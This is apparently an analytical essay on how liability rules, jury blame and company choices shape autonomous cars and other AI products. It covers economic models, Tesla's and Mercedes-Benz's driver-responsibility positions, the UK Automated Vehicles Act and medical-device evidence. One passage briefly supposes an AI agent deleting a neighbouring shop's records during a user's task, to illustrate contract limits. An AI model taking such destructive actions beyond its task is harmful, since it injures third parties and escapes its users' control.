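According to Awad and colleagues, manufacturers include expected liability in the price, and will charge much more if they can't estimate it. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Semi-Autonomous Cars* quotes a similar warning that the development of self-driving cars will be "dogged by uncertainty" unless we understand how people assign blame. Because there have been so few verdicts on driverless cars, the extra charge is probably larger for them than for supervised cars.

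A good safety record might also help sales, but only if buyers can see it and care about it. Guerra, Parisi and Pi (2021), in *Liability for robots II*, point out that people who can avoid liability by using a robot carefully have little reason to pay more for one that is safer for others. They also note that a robot's weaknesses often appear only after the sale. But a serious driverless crash could hurt a company's sales far more than an ordinary crash. Rachlinski and Wistrich quote Aviral Shrivastava's warning that such an accident "can shut down the entire industry".

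### Models of fully autonomous cars

Economists have built formal models of how liability rules affect safety. They mostly compare negligence with *strict liability*, under which people pay for the harm they cause no matter how careful they were.

*Car accidents in the age of robots* (De Chiara, Elizalde and colleagues, 2021) models a single manufacturer that sells fully autonomous cars to people who could drive themselves instead. Buyers avoid the effort of driving carefully, and the manufacturer takes over their liability. How much they will pay for these benefits depends on the liability rule for human drivers.

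Suppose driving carefully costs someone $300 a year in effort and still causes $500 a year in expected harm to others. Under strict liability, this driver owes the $500, and so would pay up to $800 a year more for a driverless car. Under negligence, a careful driver owes nothing for accidents, and so would pay only up to $300 more. Now suppose the manufacturer is strictly liable, and that updates and expected damages cost it $400 a year per car. It can recover that cost from buyers if drivers are strictly liable too, but not if they are liable only for negligence. Under negligence, people therefore keep driving themselves at a total cost of $800 a year, although the driverless car would reduce it to $400.

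Fewer people buy driverless cars when the law makes the manufacturer pay for accidents that a careful human driver would not have to pay for. This is the closest any of these models comes to a blame asymmetry, and it doesn't depend on prejudice against machines. De Chiara and colleagues find the opposite problem when drivers are strictly liable and the manufacturer is liable only for negligence. Too many people then buy driverless cars, because buying one frees them from a liability that a careful manufacturer doesn't take on.

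They favour strict liability for both while the technology is developing. Once it is mature, they would perhaps favour negligence, because pedestrians who expect full compensation may be less careful. Strict liability for the manufacturer also gives owners no reason to limit their travel, since the manufacturer pays for the additional accidents. They suggest that owners pay the state after each crash, an amount that depends on the quality of the car's technology.

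*Automatorts* (Talley, 2019, preliminary draft) starts from the fact that a driverless car can't decide to be more careful in a particular moment. In the model, its designer chooses in advance how many kinds of dangerous situation the software can handle. The car avoids every accident in those situations and contributes nothing to safety in any other. A court can therefore judge whether the design was good enough, but asking whether the car was paying attention would make no sense.

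A designer that never has to pay damages has no reason to invest in safety. If it always has to pay, pedestrians have no reason to be careful, and the designer spends too much on safety to make up for their carelessness. A negligence rule for the design can work better, but the designer may still find it cheaper to fall short of the standard and pay the damages. This is partly because damages cover only the victim's injury and leave out the effort pedestrians make to avoid cars the software can't control.

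Talley shows that higher damages can correct this. The amount to add to the victim's loss is the cost of a pedestrian's precautions in one encounter divided by the chance of an accident. If the precautions cost $2 and the chance is 1 in 100,000, the added amount is $200,000, so an injury worth $1 million should lead to damages of $1.2 million. An award 20% above the victim's loss is therefore not always a mistake. But this doesn't justify what the judges in the Yellow Cab study did, because they had no information about pedestrians' precautions and were supposed to compensate only for pain and suffering.

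The draft also predicts that driverless cars will lose buyers in states whose product liability law comes close to true strict liability, because victims there bear the losses from accidents that careful human drivers still cause. Most states call their product liability strict, but Talley explains that many of them apply something close to negligence to design defects.

*Liability Design for Autonomous Vehicles and Human-Driven Vehicles* (Di, Chen and Talley, 2020) also accounts for other traffic. In its model, a lawmaker sets the liability rule, a manufacturer then chooses how good its cars' sensors are, and human drivers decide how careful to be. If a fifth of the cars are driverless and cars meet at random, 64% of encounters are between two human drivers, 32% between a human driver and a driverless car, and 4% between two driverless cars.

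In the model, people may drive less carefully once driverless cars have made the roads safer. A manufacturer that relies on its cars' current safety record could therefore underestimate its future accidents. A well-chosen liability rule can counter this drop in care by making careless drivers pay more of the loss.

### Models with a person in charge

Guerra and colleagues propose a liability rule for robots that still have a human operator. A careless operator or victim pays for the accident. If both were careful, the manufacturer pays, even if the robot had no defect. They call this *manufacturer residual liability*. It gives the operator and the victim a reason to be careful, and the manufacturer a reason to prevent accidents that their care would not.

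A manufacturer that is liable for harm includes its expected liability in the robot's price. In a competitive market, a safer robot is therefore also cheaper, and buyers don't need to know how safe it is. The manufacturer could charge by the mile or by the operation to discourage overuse, or lease its robots so that it can replace old ones.

The rule also gives manufacturers a reason to record what operators do, because they don't have to pay if they can prove the operator was careless. Guerra and colleagues think this monitoring will make operators more careful. But the records can also help victims' lawyers, as Tesla's record of the driver's repeated lockouts did in *Benavides*.

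*Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2025) studies AI that gives advice, such as a program that helps a doctor interpret an X-ray. The manufacturer chooses how accurate to make the AI, and the user decides how much effort to put into their own judgment. If users know how accurate the AI is, it is best for them to bear all the liability. They will pay more for an accurate system because it reduces what they expect to owe, so the manufacturer still has a reason to make it accurate.

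This no longer holds if users overestimate the AI. They put too little effort into their own judgment, and the manufacturer can profit from their mistake by choosing the wrong level of accuracy. Making the manufacturer pay part of the damages may then help, but not always, partly because users who owe less may try even less.

Buyers who make a similar mistake and trust a supervised system too much can keep it on the market, even if they could pay everything they owe. In the carmaker example, drivers owe $1.4 million for the supervised system's two accidents. If they believed it would have only half an accident over the same distance, they would expect to owe $0.35 million. The supervised system would then seem to cost the company and its buyers $0.95 million together, less than the $1.2 million for the unsupervised one.

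### What happens if juries are biased

None of these five models includes judges or jurors who are biased for or against machines. In De Chiara's and Talley's models, courts know how much care each party should have taken. Di's model divides losses by a fixed formula. In Guerra's model, courts can't tell how much research a manufacturer should have done, but they correctly recognise careless operators. In Obidzinski and Oytana's model, the law sets the shares of liability, so the only biased person is the user. They do mention that courts can misjudge who was negligent, which often leads companies to take more precautions than are worthwhile. But unlike a bias, which consistently favours one side, such errors can go either way.

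In the models, a company also can't choose between a supervised and an unsupervised version of the same product. Each model assumes a particular kind of machine and predicts how safe the manufacturer will make it or how many people will buy it.

A small extension of Guerra's model shows how biased juries could lead manufacturers to spend too little on safety research. In that model, a manufacturer halves the accident losses by doubling its research spending. Suppose spending $10 million leaves $10 million in losses, and operators and victims are always careful. A manufacturer that has to pay for all the losses will spend $10 million on research, for a total cost of $20 million. But participants in the experiments by Avery and by Beckers and colleagues often blamed drivers who had little chance to react. If jurors wrongly found the operator careless in 70% of cases, the manufacturer would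 pay for only 30% of the losses. It would cut its research spending to about $5.5 million, losses would rise to $18.3 million, and the total cost would be $23.7 million.

If jurors instead judged operators correctly but awarded 20% too much, the manufacturer would spend about $11 million on research and leave $9.1 million in losses, for a total of $20.1 million, barely more than the ideal. In this model, slightly excessive awards do much less damage than not holding the manufacturer liable in most cases. But the model assumes that the manufacturer will sell the robot whatever happens. If higher awards lead it not to sell a much safer machine, as Rachlinski and Wistrich fear, the damage could be far greater.

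## What companies have done about autonomy and liability

In January 2026 Mercedes-Benz dropped the only system on sale to American drivers that let them stop watching the road. Economic models of liability can explain such a choice, because a carmaker may owe less for a supervised system than for a safer unsupervised one. But carmakers also have technical, regulatory and commercial reasons to keep a driver in charge, and they usually cite those.

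### "The driver is fully responsible"

Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a support page for its most capable system, makes owners responsible for the car's speed and control whether the system is on or off. The car monitors the driver, but Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised) Limitations* says this monitoring may fail to warn someone who isn't paying attention, and that the driver is responsible even then.

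Mercedes-Benz takes the same position on its supervised systems. It told the American road safety regulator that the driver "remains fully responsible for all driving tasks" when its steering assistance is on.

Robertson (2024), in *Litigating Partial Autonomy*, argues that this position is probably wrong, both as a description of American law and as a policy. Under product liability law, a driver's carelessness usually reduces what the maker of a defective car owes but doesn't eliminate it. If a company's marketing encouraged drivers to trust the system, and they then couldn't retake control in time, she expects the company to bear the main liability, perhaps with a reduction for the driver's fault.

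Her policy argument is that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm most cheaply. The better a car's system drives, the less attention the driver pays, which undermines the benefit of combining a machine that doesn't get bored with a person who is better at handling surprises. A carmaker can respond by limiting where the system works or by monitoring the driver more closely, while drivers can't stop themselves from getting bored, even if they try harder.

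A year later, the jury in *Benavides v. Tesla* held Tesla liable but put most of the fault on the driver, which supports about half of her prediction.

Telling drivers that they are fully responsible can save a company money, even if no court accepts the claim in full. In the experiment by Beckers and colleagues, some participants who blamed the driver pointed to the instructions in the manual. A statement that shifts even a few percentage points of fault to the driver could save the company millions of dollars in a case the size of *Benavides*.

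Robertson also describes *autonowashing*, Liza Dixon's term for exaggerating what a car's automation can do. In 2020 Elon Musk said that Tesla was very close to level 5. Six months later, a Tesla lawyer told California regulators that both of its systems were level 2. Robertson calls the driver's position a double bind, because the company encourages trust in the system and then blames the driver for trusting it. She suggests that customers sue for fraud or breach of warranty when a company oversells its automation, so that the company pays before anyone gets hurt.

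### Tesla's changes of name

Tesla has renamed its driving systems several times, mostly under pressure from regulators. In November 2023 California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) accused Tesla of misleading customers with the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability". Tesla then changed the second name to "Full Self-Driving (Supervised)". In December 2025 the DMV ruled that "Autopilot" was misleading too and gave Tesla 60 days to act. The California DMV's *Tesla Takes Corrective Action to Avoid DMV Suspension* (2026) confirms that Tesla stopped using the word in its marketing in the state, avoiding a 30-day suspension of its licences.

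The company had already gone further in January, when it stopped offering Autopilot as a separate product in the United States and Canada. Electrek (2026) points out that this also steered owners towards Full Self-Driving, which they have to pay for. According to S&P Global's *Tesla rolls out FSD v14.3 update with MLIR rewrite*, a 2026 software update then replaced "Autopilot" on the car's screen with "Self-Driving", a name that seems to claim at least as much autonomy.

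Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reports that Tesla now sells the system in Europe as "Tesla Assisted Driving" but hasn't changed the system's name in the United States. Germany's transport ministry had called the old name misleading because the driver must pay attention at all times and remains fully responsible. Tesla offered the new name in talks with the ministry, and Germany agreed to support the system's approval across the European Union.

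The *Benavides* verdict came in August 2025, a few months before Tesla dropped Autopilot, so it may have influenced the decision. But the California ruling came closer to the change and dealt directly with the name. Tesla may also have wanted to sell subscriptions.

None of these changes made the cars less automated. Some owners now use Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips, according to TechSpot's *Some Tesla owners are using Full Self-Driving for 95% of their trips* (2026), but they are still legally in control. Automating more of the driving without changing the driver's legal duty suits a company that expects juries to blame the supervising driver.

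Liability still matters at this scale. Full Self-Driving costs $99 a month in the United States, or $1,188 a year. About 204,000 subscribers would have to pay for a full year to cover the $242.6 million that Tesla owes under the *Benavides* verdict.

Tesla's advertising could make its position harder to defend. In July 2026 the company posted a video of a 93-year-old woman who uses Full Self-Driving to visit her family. Brian White, an injury lawyer, argues in *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer* (Osmonbekov, 2026) that the older people who would gain most from such a car are often the least able to supervise it. He thinks Tesla risks liability if its marketing leads them to trust the system too much. Injury lawyers have an interest in saying so, but jurors might well hesitate to blame drivers for reacting slowly if the company had encouraged them to rely on the car.

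### Mercedes accepts responsibility, then drops the system

In 2022 Mercedes said it would take legal responsibility if a car crashed while its Drive Pilot system was driving. Drive Pilot was a level 3 system, so drivers could watch a film while it was on but had to take over when prompted. According to the Irish Times' *Mercedes set to take legal responsibility for ‘autonomous’ car crashes*, the company hoped to remove a major obstacle to self-driving cars. It apparently saw accepting liability as a way to attract customers.

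Mercedes-Benz accepted responsibility only for faults in its Drive Pilot technology, according to *Mercedes to accept legal responsibility for accidents involving self-driving cars*. The system gave ten seconds' warning before handing over control, and Mercedes would not be liable if the driver failed to take over in time. This is narrower than a report quoted in CarAdvice's *‘Very significant’: The Mercedes-Benz decision that could fast track autonomous cars*, which said a crash with Drive Pilot on would be "Mercedes' problem, not yours". A research director quoted in IMI's *Why Mercedes-Benz is taking responsibility for its Drive Pilot technology* says the company made its statement about responsibility with German law in mind.

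In its account of the law, last updated in 2024, Mercedes-Benz wrote that liability depends on the individual case. Under that account, a driver who fails to take due care is liable along with the vehicle's keeper, and the manufacturer may be liable for a defect, as with an ordinary car. Mercedes therefore accepted little liability in writing beyond what the law already required.

Ten seconds may be too short for a driver to get ready to take over, judging by the handoff research Avery reviewed. A driver could therefore lose the company's protection before being ready to drive, and Avery's own results suggest that jurors might not have made up for that lost protection.

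Mercedes has replaced Drive Pilot with a supervised system that can do much more.

| | Drive Pilot | MB.Drive Assist Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Level | 3 | 2 (Mercedes calls it "2++") |
| Where it works | In the US, some highways in California and Nevada, by day, in good weather, up to 40 mph | Highways and city streets, for the whole route |
| What the driver must do | Take over when asked | Watch the road throughout |
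| Who is responsible for the driving | Mercedes, for faults in the system, until the handoff | The driver |

The switch from the first column to the second moves responsibility from the company to its customers, as the models would predict. Mercedes gives other reasons. Dnistran, in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*, quotes a spokesman saying that Drive Pilot didn't benefit customers much, and adds that it was very expensive to build. American buyers paid $2,500 a year for a system that worked mainly in traffic jams. WardsAuto reports that the company also had difficulty certifying a level 3 system state by state.

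These reasons are plausible, because ordinary liability costs were probably small compared with the subscription. Waymo's insurance comparison implies that human drivers cause about one injury claim per million miles. If an owner used Drive Pilot for 2,000 miles a year, the system crashed as often as a human driver, and each claim cost Mercedes $100,000, Mercedes could expect to pay about $200 a year. A rare verdict in the tens of millions could change this calculation, particularly for a product with few subscribers, but crashes at 40 mph or less are less likely to kill anyone.

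Liability could also have hurt Drive Pilot indirectly. A company that has to answer for every fault will want its system to work only in easy conditions, and this restriction made Drive Pilot so unattractive. But regulators set similar limits. The California DMV's permit ruled out city streets, construction zones, heavy rain and heavy fog. United Nations rules have allowed level 3 cars to go up to 130 km/h since January 2023, but Mercedes never sold a version that fast. The company may have been legally cautious, or it may have found such a car difficult to build. A level 3 car needs backup systems for steering, braking and power, which the new supervised system lacks.

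Mercedes at first planned to return to level 3 with a faster version, but by November 2026 it had changed its mind. Its technology chief, Jörg Burzer, said the company would improve its level 2 systems and then go straight to level 4, which he expects in production cars after 2030 (快科技, *全球L3鼻祖亲手“判死刑”！奔驰弃用L3自动驾驶*, 2026). He explained that being first with a technology doesn't mean it meets customers' needs (IT之家, *奔驰承认L3自动驾驶太超前，当下专心搞L2未来直接上L4*, 2026). In the meantime, Mercedes has announced a motorway system that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel at up to 130 km/h, as long as they are always ready to take over (Ashby, *Mercedes-Benz announces hands-free driving for Germany and the US*, 2026).

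Mercedes seems to have moved from level 3 to level 4 because level 3 cost too much for what it offered. Avoiding liability probably wasn't the main reason, since level 4 would leave nobody in the car to share the blame. The company, which is also testing a level 4 robotaxi in Abu Dhabi, seems willing to accept liability for a product that earns enough.

Not all other carmakers are retreating from level 3. General Motors plans to offer "eyes-off" driving on its big pickups and SUVs, which are its best-selling and most profitable vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026). GM would probably have started with lower-selling vehicles if juries were its main concern.

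### When nobody in the car is driving

A robotaxi company is responsible for its car's driving and has no customer at the wheel to blame, though it may be able to blame another driver, a pedestrian or a supplier. Such companies exist, so expected liability doesn't always prevent full autonomy. Saving on wages also gives them a strong reason, unrelated to juries, to remove drivers. A taxi company normally pays for its employed drivers' mistakes, so it gives up much less legal protection by removing them than a carmaker does when its cars no longer need customers to drive.

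Tesla sells cars that drivers must supervise and also runs its own robotaxis. Osmonbekov reports that Tesla's robotaxis in Austin had 14 crashes in 800,000 miles. If private owners had been supervising those cars, Tesla could have argued that the owners were responsible. It can't make that argument about its own taxis, even with an employee on board to watch the road. Researchers could learn a lot by comparing how cautiously the company sets up similar software in the two kinds of car, although any difference might also arise because robotaxis work in smaller areas that the company can study in advance.

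Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 moves responsibility for how an authorised self-driving car behaves from the person in the driving seat to an authorised company. This company is the "authorised self-driving entity", which the Irish Times wrongly describes as a public agency. The Act follows proposals by the Law Commissions, which recommend changes to the law. Under those proposals, the person in the seat becomes a "user-in-charge", and prosecutors can't charge them with offences such as dangerous driving or running a red light while the car drives itself. The user still has to insure the car and make sure that children wear seat belts.

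The immunity is from prosecution, so it doesn't determine who compensates a victim. An earlier law, the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, makes the insurer pay first when an insured car causes an accident while driving itself. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was at fault, including the manufacturer.

The Law Commissions also wanted a "bright line" between self-driving cars and driver assistance, and new offences for marketing that confuses the two. This would make it hard for a company to sell a car as self-driving and still treat the owner as the driver. Britain could become a comparison case for the United States, because a British carmaker has almost no reason to worry about civil juries. If companies in Britain keep human supervisors for as long as American companies do, juries are probably not the main reason American companies keep them.

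### Approving what an AI has decided

Medical companies face a similar choice. If a tool only assists, the doctor makes the diagnosis and is the natural person to sue. Digital Diagnostics, however, sells software that detects diabetic eye disease without a doctor interpreting the images, and has said that it accepts liability for the software's errors when clinics use it properly. Such a product would otherwise be hard to sell, because few clinics would want to answer for a diagnosis that none of their doctors had made.

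Human approval can also be relaxed in stages, as it is for an AI's prescriptions in a pilot that began in Utah in October 2026. While a physician approves each prescription, a harmed patient has an obvious person to blame. As that approval disappears, attention should shift to the company. But a staged trial is also a sensible way to test whether the AI is safe, so the early approvals don't show that anyone was worried about lawsuits.

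When an AI agent asks its user to confirm a payment or the deletion of a file, the request can prevent a mistake, and it also creates a record that the user agreed. The design of these requests can suggest which purpose matters more to the company. A request that explains the risk and appears only before serious actions probably prevents harm. If users have to approve so many trivial steps that they stop reading, the requests do little for safety but might still help the company in court.

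Contract terms give companies only limited protection from liability. Suppose an AI agent deletes a neighbouring shop's records, as in the story by Nguyen and colleagues. Even if the user accepted terms that put all responsibility on users, the neighbour did not, and can still sue the company. An *indemnity*, a promise by one party to cover the other's losses, might then let the company recover the money from the user, if the user has any.

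### How liability changed medical devices

The best evidence that liability affects what companies develop comes from medicine. Galasso and Luo (2019), in *Punishing Robots*, start with a simple model of a company deciding how hard to work on a new technology. The chance that it succeeds, which also measures its research effort, is

*x* = (*b*ₙ − *b*ₒ) + (*r*ₒ − *r*ₙ)*H*.

Here *b* is the profit from a technology before liability, *r* is the probability that it injures someone, and *H* is the expected liability cost of an injury. The subscripts stand for the new and old technologies. Suppose the new one adds 0.3 to profit.

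| Liability cost of an injury (*H*) | Effort if the new technology is riskier by 0.1 | Effort if it is safer by 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |

Higher liability therefore discourages risky inventions and encourages safe ones. But the model assumes that an injury costs the company the same with either technology, which isn't true when the new technology removes the supervisor. In the carmaker example, the unsupervised system had half as many accidents, but each one cost the company 3.6 times as much, so liability discouraged the safer product.

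Some of the evidence supports the part of the model in which liability encourages innovation. Viscusi and Moore compared large American manufacturers' research spending with their liability insurance costs in the early 1980s. Companies with higher insurance costs spent more on research, except where those costs were very high. Galasso and Luo studied states that capped damages between 1985 and 2005 for losses such as pain and suffering. The caps lowered what doctors could expect to pay in malpractice cases, and medical device patents fell by 15% on average. The drop was largest in the fields where patients were most likely to sue. Galasso and Luo think doctors who had less to fear from lawsuits bought fewer devices that help prevent mistakes.

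Doctors' liability seems to have encouraged companies to invent safer devices, even though the companies weren't paying the damages. This bears on Awad and colleagues' worry that carmakers will have little reason to improve supervised cars if juries blame the driver. Drivers' liability may have a weaker effect, though, because a hospital chooses equipment with expert advice and knows that patients sue, while many drivers probably underestimate both how often the system fails and how much of the blame they would get.

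The other main finding shows how fear of lawsuits can stop a technology. Many lawsuits bankrupted Vitek, a leading maker of jaw implants, in 1990. Patients then sued DuPont, which had supplied a raw material and earned only a few thousand dollars from these implants. DuPont won every case, but it took ten years and cost more than $40 million. Other suppliers stopped selling to implant makers. Over the next five years, the number of patents for other kinds of implants fell substantially compared with patents for non-implant medical devices. In 1998 Congress protected suppliers that had no part in designing or making the implants.

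DuPont's experience is a warning for AI because many AI products are built on another company's general model. If a small firm builds a medical or legal tool on such a model and goes bankrupt after an accident, the people harmed may sue the model's developer, which has far more money and may have earned very little from the tool. The developer could respond by banning medical and legal uses. It might do so even if it expected to win at trial, since DuPont retreated without ever losing. Fair verdicts would not prevent such a retreat if reaching them is too expensive.

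But these studies mostly count patents. A company can patent a self-driving system and never sell it, or sell the same system with or without a supervisor. The evidence from damages caps is about liability in general, so it doesn't show what happens when jurors are harsher on a machine than on a person.

### Are juries the reason?

Mercedes cited customers and regulation, not juries, when it explained why it gave up Drive Pilot. That is only weak evidence that juries didn't matter. The internal memo in the General Motors fuel tank case shows why a company might not write down that it kept a less safe system because juries would blame the driver. Any such document would be most likely to become public through a lawsuit.

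Technical limits alone explain much of the shift from full autonomy to driver assistance. Robertson describes how Ford closed its self-driving company, Argo AI, in 2022 and turned to driver assistance, as did the chip company Mobileye. The industry had found that the last tenth of the work towards full autonomy was much harder than the rest. All this happened before the first of the three Autopilot trials, so those verdicts can't have caused it, though companies may already have expected harsh ones.

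Regulation is harder to separate from liability as a reason for keeping a driver in charge, because a supervising driver affects both. Mercedes needed a special permit to sell Drive Pilot in California, but a carmaker can sell a level 2 system, which the driver must supervise, there without one. A company that keeps the driver in charge avoids the permit and also has someone to share the blame, and we can't tell from the choice alone which it wanted. Insurance isn't a fully independent reason either, because an insurer that expects harsh verdicts will charge more.

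Comparing states wouldn't settle whether limits on damages lead companies to introduce unsupervised systems sooner. Arizona bars punitive damages in some product cases and is also a popular place to run driverless cars. But it has wide roads and little rain, and Waymo also operates in California. A better test would use Galasso and Luo's approach of following states that change their limits on damages, and check whether companies then introduce these systems sooner there than in states that kept the same law.

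Evidence that companies respond to the size of awards would not show that they respond to a blame asymmetry. To test that, researchers would need something that changes how companies expect juries to judge machines but leaves the technology, regulations and demand unchanged. An experiment could come close by telling a random half of a group of product managers and insurers that jurors are harsher on machines, then asking the whole group to choose between a supervised and an unsupervised version of the same system. If the two halves made similar choices, the asymmetry would probably matter little to real decisions too.
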